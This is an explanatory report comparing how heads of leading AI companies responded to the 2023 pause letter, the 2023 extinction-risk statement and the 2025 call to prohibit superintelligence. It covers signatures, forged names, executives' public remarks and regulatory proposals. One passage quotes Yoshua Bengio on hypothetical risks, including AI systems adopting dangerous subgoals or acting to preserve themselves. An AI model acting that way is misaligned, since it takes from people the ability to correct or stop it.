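# How frontier AI chief executives answered the 2023 pause letter and the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence

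## The three documents and whom they asked to act

Between March 2023 and October 2025, two non-profit organisations in the United States published three short texts about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence and collected signatures under them. The Future of Life Institute, which has worked since 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale harm, wrote the first and the third. The Center for AI Safety, which does research and advocacy on similar risks, published the second. In the pause letter of March 2023, the signatories asked AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. In the extinction statement of May 2023, they named human extinction from AI as a risk for the world to reduce. In the superintelligence statement of October 2025, they called for a prohibition on building AI that far exceeds human ability. Most heads of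 the leading AI companies signed neither the first nor the third, though several signed the second. (A later text, the pacing letter of July 2026, came from AI company staff.)

A frontier AI company trains models at or near the highest capability of the day. It produces each model in a training run, a long computation that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs fit a very large body of data. When the pause letter appeared, the leading model was GPT-4, which OpenAI had released earlier that month.

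### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors". If the labs could not arrange such a pause quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

The pause letter called for a joint halt. Its signatories wanted everyone to stop at once and did not say who should move first. This is not exactly a unilateral pause, which is a halt by one company whatever its rivals do, or a conditional pause, which is a promise to halt if other named parties halt too or if a stated danger sign appears. An executive who replied that his company could not stop alone was objecting to something the signatories had not requested, but they gave him no procedure for getting his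 competitors to stop too.

The Future of Life Institute's staff wrote in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that they believed the labs' leaders would like a pause themselves but might feel competitive pressure to keep training. A public commitment by all the labs would relieve that pressure. The staff could point to the leaders' public remarks about risk and regulation, but those remarks don't show that the leaders wanted to stop. The staff also argued that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. They cited as a precedent the halt that scientists called on some recombinant DNA experiments before the Asilomar conference of 1975. The comparison is imperfect because those scientists were not running companies in a commercial race.

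During the pause, the labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside auditors would check. The protocols would have to be strict enough to make compliant systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research would continue, and existing products would stay on the market. The institute also wanted new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, and legal liability for harm that AI causes.

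The letter did not specify exactly which training runs should pause or when the pause should end. It gave no measure of "more powerful than GPT-4". In the FAQs, the Future of Life Institute suggested using the total computation in a training run as a proxy and pausing runs above some threshold, but it proposed no number. Six months was the minimum length of the pause, and the institute conceded in the same FAQs that the coordination it had in mind would take longer. A reader who thought adequate protocols were years away could fairly interpret the letter as a request for a pause lasting years.

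The institute's page dates the letter 22 March 2023, but the text became public about a week later. The institute had embargoed it, but somebody shared it on social media early. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023), an announcement from the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded, dates his signature to 29 March.

### OpenAI's remark about compute

To support its timing, the institute quoted OpenAI, one of the companies it was addressing. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a post of February 2023, described how the company meant to approach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI systems generally smarter than humans. OpenAI wrote that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and that the most advanced efforts might need to agree to "limit the rate of growth of compute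 used for creating new models", compute being the amount of calculation that goes into a model. The institute responded in the pause letter, "We agree. That point is now."

The quotation is accurate, but the two positions were further apart than the response suggests. OpenAI had written about the leading developers agreeing to slow growth at an unspecified later date. The institute wanted training beyond the level of GPT-4 to stop immediately.

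Other passages of the post come closer to the letter. OpenAI favoured public standards for when a developer should stop a training run, and it wanted major governments to have insight into runs above a certain scale. It also thought it would probably be important for developers to coordinate to slow down "at critical junctures". It rejected a permanent stop as neither possible nor desirable. The post did not define a critical juncture, so nobody outside OpenAI could have used it to work out whether March 2023 was one, and the company remained free to say that it was not.

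### The extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety released the second text, the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, on 30 May 2023. Its signatories agree that the world should make it a priority to reduce "the risk of extinction from AI", and they name pandemics and nuclear war as other dangers on that scale. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Cambridge, first proposed the statement, according to CNN (2023).

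The statement was deliberately brief. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, that he wanted to unite experts who might disagree about particular risks or how to prevent them. He thought a menu of 30 interventions would dilute the message. The German broadcaster DW immediately noted the drawback in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*, pointing out that the sentence contains nothing on how to reduce the risk or who should do it.

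In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), Hendrycks called for guardrails, new institutions and the level of international effort that the world had put into nuclear risk. The signatories signed only the one-sentence statement, so the press release is evidence of Hendrycks's views rather than theirs.

### The superintelligence statement

The third text, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would end only when there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, as well as "strong public buy-in". A context paragraph above the demand describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, and notes that many leading AI companies have the stated goal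 of building it within the coming decade. The institute's launch release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), used the lower bar of outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks. The difference could matter to a company asking whether its next model falls under the prohibition.

The institute publicly launched the statement on 22 October 2025, the date of Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), but its own pages again give conflicting dates. Its list of open letters gives 22 September 2025, and the web copy of the launch release gives 27 March 2026. The September date is probably when the institute settled the text or began to gather names, as with the pause letter.

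Even people who welcomed the statement disagree about how much the signatories were asking for. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed it, said in the launch release that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* nevertheless reported it under a headline about a "Superintelligence Moratorium". The commentary *New statement calls for not building superintelligence* interprets the statement narrowly, as saying that under anything like present conditions, nobody should take an action with a substantial chance of directly bringing about superintelligence. It argues that there is value in making that view common knowledge without asking for a particular short-term policy.

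The narrow reading fits the text, which sets no threshold of computation and lists no forbidden training runs. But the text leaves unclear how the prohibition would apply to a company that has announced superintelligence as its goal. The company's present models may be steps towards what the signatories want to prohibit, or they may be ordinary products outside the prohibition. The text also does not specify who would impose the prohibition or who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus.

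| | Pause letter | Extinction statement | Superintelligence statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Future of Life Institute | Center for AI Safety | Future of Life Institute |
| Date on the institute's page | 22 March 2023 | Not applicable | 22 September 2025 |
| Public release | About 29 March 2023 | 30 May 2023 | 22 October 2025 |
| Demand | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Make the risk of extinction from AI a global priority | Prohibit the development of superintelligence |
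| For how long | At least six months | No period | No fixed period |
| Of whom | All AI labs, with governments as the fallback | Nobody in particular | Nobody by name |
| What would end the measure | No explicit condition; labs should use the time to write and adopt shared safety protocols | No measure to end | Broad scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public buy-in |
| Verification | Yes, but no method | No mention | No mention |
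| Government action | A moratorium if the labs do not pause quickly; also new regulators and oversight | No mention | Implicit in "prohibition"; no government or law named |

### What a signature commits a person to

None of these signatures binds anyone in law. They differ in what the signatory can do the next day without contradicting himself.

The extinction statement ranks a risk and is compatible with every policy except treating that risk as negligible. A chief executive can sign it and then start a larger training run, provided he believes his company's work lowers the danger or at least does not raise it. He can also sign it and lobby for licensing or a treaty.

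The other two texts endorse a remedy, and someone who shares the fear may still reject the remedy as unworkable or harmful. The head of a frontier AI company who signed the pause letter would also have been asking himself to stop, because he belonged to the group the signatories were addressing. If he then trained a system more powerful than GPT-4 within the six months, he could have defended the decision by saying that the other key actors had not joined the pause, but he would have had to give that explanation.

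The superintelligence statement creates a less immediate conflict, but in one way a deeper one. On the narrow reading, a signatory could keep training current models but could not comfortably keep advertising superintelligence as the company's purpose while both conditions remained unmet. This was a practical issue at Microsoft, which announced a superintelligence unit under Mustafa Suleyman in November 2025, the month after the statement, according to Business Today's *Microsoft reshuffles AI leadership, brings new head of Copilot* (2026).

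### The executives and their posts

Nine executives' answers are worth following across the three documents. Some of these executives changed jobs between documents, so they did not always have the same power to halt a training run.

| Executive | March and May 2023 | October 2025 | Latest post in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive, OpenAI | Same | Same |
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive, Anthropic | Same | Same |
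| Demis Hassabis | Chief executive, DeepMind; from April, Google DeepMind | Chief executive, Google DeepMind | Chair, Google DeepMind, and chief scientist, Alphabet |
| Sundar Pichai | Chief executive, Google and Alphabet | Same | Same |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Chief executive, Meta | Same | Same |
| Elon Musk | Chief executive, Tesla and SpaceX; owner of Twitter | Chief executive, Tesla and SpaceX; head of xAI | Same |
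| Satya Nadella | Chief executive and chairman, Microsoft | Same | Same |
| Mustafa Suleyman | Chief executive, Inflection AI | Chief executive, Microsoft AI | Same, but without charge of the Copilot assistant |
| Emad Mostaque | Chief executive, Stability AI | No longer at Stability AI, which he left in March 2024 | No post at Stability AI |

Hassabis's position changed twice. In April 2023, between the pause letter and the extinction statement, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, and put him in charge of the combined unit. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reported that he gave up the chief executive's title on 5 August 2026. Google's *Featured authors* page now lists him as chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. According to Reuters' *Google shakes up AI leadership,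 DeepMind CEO Hassabis new chief scientist*, Koray Kavukcuoglu took over the daily running of the unit as senior vice president, so it no longer has a chief executive. AFP's *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division, Demis Hassabis Becomes Company's Chief Scientist* (2026) quoted a post in which Hassabis wrote that he was handing over his operational duties to concentrate on the big picture. Anything he has said about slowing down since then therefore comes from an influential adviser who no longer manages the training.

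Suleyman moved from his own company to Microsoft in 2024. He reports directly to Nadella, according to The Indian Express' *Microsoft shakes up Copilot teams, Mustafa Suleyman ‘freed up’ for superintelligence push*. In March 2026 he gave up Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, to concentrate on building models. He kept the title of Microsoft AI chief executive, which Okemwa still used that June in *Microsoft AI CEO says AI will take over mundane tasks* (2026). Google and Microsoft therefore each have two people to watch, one close to the research and one with authority over the whole company.

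### Declining and not signing

A list of signatures shows who agreed to sign, but it doesn't reliably show who refused. An executive may be missing because he refused, never answered, disliked one clause, or had lawyers at his company who advised against signing. "Declined" is accurate only if someone asked him to sign and he said no, or if he refused publicly. Otherwise, it is accurate to say only that he did not sign.

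Anyone could sign the pause letter through a form on the Future of Life Institute's website, and news organisations around the world covered the letter. The chief executives of leading AI companies therefore did not need an invitation to sign. If one of them did not sign, that is some evidence that he did not want his name on the letter, but it does not show which part he objected to.

Names that do appear also need checking. In the pause letter's first days, people falsely added others' names, and the Future of Life Institute had to tighten its process. According to the notes beside its lists, the institute now marks a signature as verified when it has been in direct contact with the person or can point to a public declaration. The Center for AI Safety confirmed its signatories by email or personal contact. For executives as prominent as these nine, a signature that has stood on either list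 for months is good evidence that they agreed to the text.

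## March to May 2023: the chief executives who declined the six-month pause

For a short time in March 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, appeared to have signed the pause letter. Gorrell reported in *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* that the names of Altman and Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, were at the top of the list before the press embargo lifted. When Gorrell asked the Future of Life Institute about them, Anthony Aguirre, then its vice-president, replied by email that both signatures "were fake", and that the institute had removed them and tightened its vetting as soon as it learned of them.

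The tighter vetting failed at first. Altman's name reappeared after the letter became public, and somebody added the rapper Ja Rule. The Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'*, citing the Guardian, listed Xi Jinping and Meta's chief scientist, Yann LeCun, among the people who had never agreed to the text. The institute then stopped showing new signatures until its staff could check them. Meanwhile, a Reuters reporter confirmed that Elon Musk and Emad Mostaque had signed.

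The false signature is not evidence of Altman's opinion, and its removal does not mean that he changed his mind. But Ken Holstein, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, did sign the letter, then changed his mind and asked the institute a day later to remove his name, according to WIRED's report *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT*.

### Sam Altman

Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokesperson, gave WIRED an early answer to the letter. She said that the company was not training GPT-5, and that it had spent more than six months on the safety and alignment of GPT-4 after training it. WIRED's reporters had seen a draft of the letter that listed "the currently-being-trained GPT-5" among the systems to pause. The final text does not mention GPT-5, and WIRED updated its story on the evening of 29 March to match. Altman posted about the letter a few times on Twitter but otherwise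 kept largely quiet, according to Business Insider's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (2023).

Altman said more about the letter on 13 April, by video link to an event on AI and business at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He said it was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause". Newsio's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman addresses letter from Musk and other tech leaders* gives that wording, while Business Insider has "lacked technical nuance", probably a looser version of the same remark. Altman also said, "The letter I don't think was the optimal way to address it."

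Altman accepted the need for caution, telling the audience, "There's parts of the thrust that I really agree with." He thought that the safety bar had to rise as capabilities became more serious. As an example, he said OpenAI had waited more than six months after training GPT-4 before releasing it, so that it could study the model.

Altman then corrected the draft's claim that OpenAI was training GPT-5. "We are not, won't for some time," he said, "so in that sense it was sort of silly." He was right about the draft, but the institute had already removed the claim from the version that people were signing by mid-April. He was calling that claim silly, so it is unfair to quote the word as his verdict on the whole letter.

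Altman also defended OpenAI's practice of releasing unfinished systems to the public. He called them "deeply imperfect" and said people needed to use them to understand their benefits and drawbacks. His argument was about release, but the signatories had asked for a halt to training.

Altman next answered publicly on 16 May, when he testified under oath before a subcommittee of the US Senate's Judiciary Committee. He said OpenAI had no plans to train the model that would become GPT-5 within the next six months (The Decoder, 2023). That period ran to mid-November, while a six-month pause starting when the letter came out would have ended in late September. Altman still would not promise to hold off, even though OpenAI expected to do much of what the signatories wanted for its next flagship model.

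Such a plan is a weaker commitment than a pause because OpenAI could change it without telling anyone, whereas the institute had asked for a halt that outsiders could check. Altman's answer would also have remained true if OpenAI had trained a system more powerful than GPT-4 under a name other than "GPT-5". Still, the plan suggests that a pause would have done little to disrupt OpenAI's work during those months, at least on its largest project, which makes immediate commercial loss a weaker explanation for Altman's position.

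At the same hearing, Altman said government intervention would be "critical to mitigate the risks of increasingly powerful models" and suggested licences or safety requirements, according to Good Morning America. In Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, he welcomed independent audits of models. He also supported an international authority, citing the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent, and conceded that the idea "sounds naive". Altman wanted institutions similar to those sought by the pause letter's signatories, but he did not want the labs to stop while they were built.

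Altman declined in the sense that he criticised the letter in public and never endorsed it. No report shows that the institute approached him personally.

### Sundar Pichai

Pichai gave the fullest answer of any of the chief executives. Kevin Roose and Casey Newton interviewed him for their podcast Hard Fork on 30 March, according to The New York Times' *Google C.E.O. Sundar Pichai on the A.I. Moment* (2023), and the episode came out the next day. The transcript, *Google CEO Sundar Pichai on AI, Bard and ChatGPT* (2023), shows that Roose raised the letter twice.

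When first asked about the letter, Pichai said that he might not agree with all the details of how to pause, but "the spirit of it is worth being out there". He recalled that Musk had been deeply concerned about AI safety in a conversation eight years earlier. He called AI "too important an area not to regulate", and also too important not to regulate well. He cited the Asilomar conference, which the Future of Life Institute had used as a precedent for a pause. He said leading experts there had begun to think about voluntary frameworks, but he didn't mention the halt in experiments.

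Roose later asked whether Google would pause. Pichai replied that it was not clear to him how anyone would do something like that. Roose suggested Pichai could email his engineers and tell them to take a six-month break.

Pichai answered "No, no, no" and asked what such a step would mean "if others aren't doing that". Roose called this a collective action problem, where everybody might be better off if all stopped but nobody gains by stopping alone. Pichai then said "there is no way to do this effectively without getting governments involved", which was the reason news reports repeated most.

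Pichai added that the letter was probably meant to start a conversation. The text reads more like a demand for an immediate halt, but the Future of Life Institute wrote in the FAQs that the proposal could "help channel the political will" for wider coordination, so his guess about the motive was at least partly right.

Newton also asked Pichai which rule he would like lawmakers to pass in the next six months. Pichai began with privacy law. He wanted legislators to build on existing regulation, such as the rules for health care, and warned against "being very opinionated early on" about a fast-changing technology. He saw some merit in transparency, so that people would know what others were doing. None of these measures would have slowed a training run. Pichai had said that only governments could make a pause work, but he did not ask them to impose one. Mollman (2023), in *Google CEO won't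 commit to pausing A.I. development*, likewise wrote that Pichai agreed with the need for regulation, "if not a moratorium".

Pichai told the hosts that he was asking his teams "to move with urgency" and that Google would soon upgrade its chatbot, Bard, to a more capable model called PaLM. The letter would have allowed that upgrade, because Google had already trained PaLM. He also described "some whiplash" from hearing some people tell him to go faster and others warn him of catastrophe.

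Pichai refused to commit to a pause, which is a little weaker than refusing to pause. But he was asked directly and gave no condition under which Google would stop.

### The executives who gave no answer

Microsoft did not respond to WIRED and declined to comment to Fortune. Its silence to reporters does not show whether Satya Nadella considered signing. Microsoft had put $10 billion into OpenAI and used OpenAI's technology in its search engine Bing, so a halt at OpenAI would have affected it directly. It left public comment to OpenAI. Meyer (2023) noted on 30 March in *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call* that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had all said very little.

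Nadella, Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis, Mark Zuckerberg and Mustafa Suleyman did not sign the letter, and the early reports in Fortune and WIRED on the companies' reactions do not quote them. The evidence does not show that any of them "rejected" the letter in the spring of 2023, even Amodei, who gave a judgement on it in 2026.

Hassabis ran DeepMind, which belonged to Alphabet, where Pichai was also chief executive. A decision by Pichai not to pause would therefore have applied to DeepMind's training runs whatever Hassabis thought of the letter. In support of its claim that top AI labs acknowledge profound risks, the Future of Life Institute's letter cites a January 2023 interview in which Hassabis urged caution. Three DeepMind research scientists, Victoria Krakovna, Zachary Kenton and Ramana Kumar, are on the institute's list of prominent signatories. Krakovna's signature was no surprise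 because she co-founded the institute, but the other two suggest that DeepMind researchers could sign the letter even though Hassabis did not.

LeCun, whose name somebody had forged on the list of signatories, openly opposed the letter. Because he was Meta's best-known voice on AI, his view can be mistaken for the company's, but he was a scientist speaking for himself, and Zuckerberg decided what Meta trained.

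The chief executives who signed mostly ran smaller companies. Kahn (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March, including Mostaque and Connor Leahy of the AI lab Conjecture. By 5 May the institute had 27,565 signatures, but none of the seven executives discussed here had signed.

### No threshold and no test

Altman's complaint about technical nuance is accurate, since the letter set no threshold, but the omission was probably easier to fix than he implied. The institute described the developers affected as "a very small pool of actors", and a handful of companies could have agreed on a figure among themselves. OpenAI was in the best position to propose one because it had kept the size of GPT-4's training run secret, so outsiders who wanted to set a threshold just above GPT-4 had to estimate that size. In the remarks from MIT that reporters quoted, Altman did not propose a threshold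 or say where a pause would be needed instead.

The institute also had a reason not to tie the pause to a particular capability. It argued in the letter that the labs were in an "out-of-control race" and that nobody was planning for the results with enough care. If that is correct, the next large training run should wait whatever the resulting model might be able to do, and a pause can begin without a test of dangerous capabilities.

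A chief executive does need a test to end the pause, and Altman's criticism is stronger here. The letter named no experiment or measurement that could show a system to be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". A company that joined the pause would have known roughly what to stop, but not what it had to demonstrate before restarting. It would have had to trust that the other labs and the outside experts would agree on something within a reasonable time. Licensing, Altman's preferred remedy, would at least require a regulator to write down what a company had to demonstrate.

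### Enforcement without governments

Pichai's objection that a voluntary pause would achieve nothing is odd, because the signatories had already conceded most of it. They wanted the companies to try first and governments to impose a moratorium if that failed. Pichai stopped short of calling for that moratorium.

There was good reason to doubt that governments would act in time. WIRED wrote that a moratorium was unlikely within six months. Arati Prabhakar, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told an Axios conference that many people were talking about pulling the plug, "but I'm not sure there is a single plug".

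The institute's answer to competitive pressure was a public commitment by every lab, which works only if each company can see that the others are keeping their word. *In Sudden Alarm* pointed out that the signatories did not suggest how anyone could verify a pause. Training happens inside data centres that a company owns or rents, and in March 2023 no inspector had a right to enter them. The institute's answer therefore did not resolve Pichai's question about what others were doing.

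But his argument does not explain why he didn't offer to stop Google's work if OpenAI and the other leading developers stopped theirs. Google would have lost nothing if they refused, and if they accepted, the companies would have had to work out verification together, which was the practical problem he had raised. Altman could have made the same offer, but he didn't in these answers either.

Competitive advantage doesn't clearly explain Pichai's decision, because the letter's terms were not obviously bad for Google. Pichai said on the podcast that Bard ran on one of the company's smaller models, and compared it to "a souped-up Civic" in a race against more powerful cars. The pause would have applied only above the level of GPT-4, so Google could have kept training up to that level while OpenAI, which was already there, stood still. But outsiders did not know how strong Google's unreleased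 models were, so Google may have had less to gain from a pause. Pichai may also have disliked an outside body setting his company's training schedule, though he didn't say so.

Other opponents of the letter made arguments that Altman and Pichai did not. Daniel Petre, a technology investor, asked whether anyone really thought the Chinese would stop, and the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that usually sides with the technology industry, wanted the United States to accelerate for the same reason. Pichai's "others" could have included Chinese companies, but he named none, and reporters quoted no remark about China from Altman's appearance at MIT. Tim Hwang, chief executive of FiscalNote, which was supplying data to ChatGPT, thought the letter's concerns were valid but found it "somewhat impractical" to tell a whole industry to stop making money. No head of a frontier AI company said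 this in public, as one would expect whether or not they thought it.

### Safety work on existing models

At MIT, Altman also said OpenAI was "doing other things on top of GPT-4" that raised "all sorts of safety issues", and he objected that the letter had left these out. The Decoder took him to mean plugins, which let ChatGPT reach the internet and operate other software.

This was a real weakness of the proposal. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who had signed the letter, sat beside Altman at the Senate hearing and told the senators that the release of plugins had quickly led other developers to build AutoGPT. He said it had direct access to the internet, could write source code and had greater powers of automation, and he feared security consequences that would be hard to predict. A pause on training would not have prevented this, because developers had made an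 existing OpenAI model more capable by connecting it to tools.

Still, Altman exaggerated when he said the letter left the subject out. The signatories wanted AI research to concentrate on making "today's powerful, state-of-the-art systems" safer, more accurate and more robust, among other things. That covers plugins, though the passage does not mention them. The pause also does not compete with the work Altman considered urgent, because a company that delays its next model has more engineers and computing power for securing its current one. His objection would count against a pause only if pausing hindered that work, and he gave no reason to think it would.

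Altman and his spokesperson both cited the six months that OpenAI spent testing GPT-4 as evidence of care. The delay shows that OpenAI could hold back a finished model for half a year and still lead the field when it released it. But the company did the testing after training and decided for itself when the model was ready, so the delay did not meet the letter's request for shared rules and outside control.

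### Opponents who rejected the premise

Altman and Pichai accepted that AI could be dangerous. "If this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong," Altman told the senators. When Roose asked how likely advanced AI was to destroy humanity, Pichai gave no figure but included that outcome in "a spectrum of possibilities", and said he would never dismiss the concerns.

LeCun and Andrew Ng, an influential computer scientist, opposed the letter for a different reason. Both have long dismissed the idea that AI threatens human survival, so they saw no emergency for a pause to address. Ng called the proposal "a terrible idea". Like Pichai, he observed that only governments could enforce a pause. Pichai concluded that governments would have to be involved and that everyone needed to think harder about how, but Ng thought that letting governments pause technologies they did not understand would be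 anti-competitive and "awful innovation policy". A pause with a precise threshold and a law behind it would have removed the main objections that Altman and Pichai gave in public, but Ng would have thought it worse than the original proposal.

A third group of critics wanted more control over AI companies but thought the letter addressed the wrong danger. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington whose research the institute cites in its first footnote, replied that "no one has developed a 'digital mind'", according to Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*. She worried about the concentration of power and damage to the supply of reliable information. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, complained that a pause would do nothing about harms already under way, including leaks of personal data and the spread of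 malicious software through AI tools. Altman made a similar point about the systems OpenAI was building on GPT-4, but these critics held companies like OpenAI responsible for the harm and would not have let the companies decide when their products were safe enough.

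## May 2023: the same executives sign the extinction-risk statement

Chief executives Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman had not signed the pause letter but signed the extinction statement. Emad Mostaque signed both. Elon Musk signed only the pause letter, and the heads of Google, Meta and Microsoft signed neither.

| Executive | Pause letter, March 2023 | Extinction statement, May 2023 |
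|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Declined | Signed |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Did not sign | Signed |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Did not sign | Signed |
| Mustafa Suleyman, Inflection AI | Did not sign | Signed |
| Emad Mostaque, Stability AI | Signed | Signed |
| Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX | Signed | Did not sign |
| Sundar Pichai, Google and Alphabet | Declined to commit to a pause | Did not sign |
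| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Did not sign | Did not sign |

In its press release of 30 May, the Center for AI Safety named Altman, Hassabis and Amodei as the "CEOs of top AI labs" who had signed. The center's list gives Suleyman and Mostaque posts that they left in 2024, so they signed either at the launch or some months later. Bill Gates also signed the statement. Somebody had earlier forged his name and Altman's on the pause letter.

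Many senior people below the chief executives also signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's list. At OpenAI, they included Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and several of the company's other co-founders signed. DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg and its chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, also signed.

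Pichai and Nadella did not sign, but James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, did, as did Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, and its chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz. Their signatures suggest that neither company forbade its executives to sign, but do not commit Pichai or Nadella to the statement. The head of a large listed company may worry more about how investors would react to his name under a warning of extinction, though that is only a guess about these two men.

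Meta was the only company whose absence the center pointed out, writing in the press release that "leaders from Meta have not signed". At least two Meta employees, a research scientist and a marketing director, are now on the list. Roose reported that LeCun had not signed by the day of the launch. Mobile World Live, a trade news site, wrote that Meta's absence fitted the company's recent message that fears about AI might be overblown. It quoted a tweet in which LeCun claimed that the most common reaction of AI researchers to "these prophecies of doom is face palming". Zuckerberg's reason for not signing is unknown.

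Musk's absence is harder to explain because he had warned about AI for years. Readers of *Statement on AI Extinction*, a post announcing the text on the Effective Altruism Forum, guessed that the organisers might not have reached him, or might not have asked him because he was controversial, but none claimed to know. Two co-founders of his company xAI, Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu, are on the list. Musk did not announce xAI until July 2023, so the center must have added their names or updated their job titles after that.

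### One sentence and no remedy

The Center for AI Safety said in a short preamble that people could find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks of advanced AI, and that it hoped a succinct statement would overcome this. It also wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared the concern, so that each would know the others were worried too. Hendrycks told Roose that the statement was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had expressed their fears only in private. He said that even people within AI wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers".

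Signing the statement did not require agreement on policy. Hendrycks said that longer statements give people small details to object to, as reported in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* (Meyer, 2023). Altman had objected that the pause letter lacked technical nuance about where a pause was needed. Meyer observed that the 22-word statement hardly contained more nuance, but it did drop the call for a pause.

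The organisers first showed the text to a few prominent experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had left Google that month to speak freely about AI's dangers. It then reached several major labs, where some employees signed. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed by the launch, according to Roose, who noted that few people at the leading labs had signed the pause letter.

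People on both sides of the argument about the pause could therefore agree that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority without giving up their positions. Anthony Aguirre and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute signed the same statement as Altman. So did Yoshua Bengio, Connor Leahy and the three DeepMind scientists who had signed the earlier letter.

The signatories also did not have to agree on how AI might cause a catastrophe. Bengio told DW about several possible routes. A person might deliberately give an AI system a harmful goal, or specify a harmless one badly. A system might adopt a dangerous subgoal while pursuing the goal people gave it, or competition might favour systems that act selfishly to preserve themselves. Bengio also wanted more research on safety, in both technology and policy.

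The choice of comparisons also affected who might sign. Some readers on the Effective Altruism Forum asked why the organisers had mentioned pandemics and nuclear war but not climate change. Others replied that many people would refuse to rank AI beside climate change, and that in the United States the comparison could provoke attacks from both left and right. These were supporters' guesses, and the organisers may have had other reasons. Bill McKibben, a prominent climate campaigner, signed anyway. He told Meyer that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and still hoped it might deal with one such challenge in time.

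Hendrycks hoped the statement would "inspire additional thought" on policies that could reduce the risks. Meyer thought its lack of detail had attracted Altman and Daniela Amodei because it made their technology sound powerful while "avoiding any concrete actions that could limit the A.I. leaders' future options". He offered no evidence of their motives, but he was right that signing didn't limit their options, since it didn't require any of the companies to change its training plans.

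### OpenAI's alternative to a pause

Altman, Hassabis and Amodei met President Joe Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris in May 2023 to discuss AI regulation. Of the three, Altman gave the most detailed public account of the regulation he wanted, in the Senate on 16 May and in an OpenAI post on 22 May.

In the Senate, Altman asked for more than licences and audits. He also supported creating a national regulator for AI, which senators discussed at the hearing, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *Senate Judiciary OpenAI Hearing* (2023). GeekWire's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman calls for incredible scrutiny of major AI tech companies* (2023) reports that he wanted oversight to concentrate on the few companies able to train the largest models, including OpenAI and its partner Microsoft.

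In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Sutskever wrote that within ten years AI systems could conceivably exceed expert skill in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They used "superintelligence" for future systems dramatically more capable than even AGI. Because such systems might pose an existential risk, they wrote, "we can't just be reactive".

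They wanted the leading developers to coordinate and suggested two ways to do it. Major governments could set up a joint project that many existing efforts would join, or the developers could agree to limit how fast the capability of the most advanced AI grew each year, with a new international organisation to back the agreement.

That organisation would resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes. It would have authority over any project above a certain level of capability or resources such as computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards, and restrict how developers deployed and secured their models. Altman and his co-authors thought tracking computing power and energy use might make this workable. Companies could voluntarily adopt parts of the scheme at first, and individual countries could then put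 it into law. The agency would deal with existential risk and let each country decide questions such as what an AI system may say.

They also listed the technical ability to make a superintelligence safe as a requirement, and called it an open research question. They wanted strong public oversight of the most powerful systems, with people around the world deciding democratically on the limits, but admitted that they did not yet know how to design such a process.

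Under this plan, the developers would not have had to stop anything in May 2023. Altman and his co-authors thought the risks of existing systems were in line with those of other internet technologies. They opposed requiring licences and audits for companies and open-source projects working below "a significant capability threshold". Much of the disagreement with the Future of Life Institute was about when the danger would begin. The institute had wanted to stop training just above the level of GPT-4, while OpenAI wanted special treatment only for systems far beyond that level.

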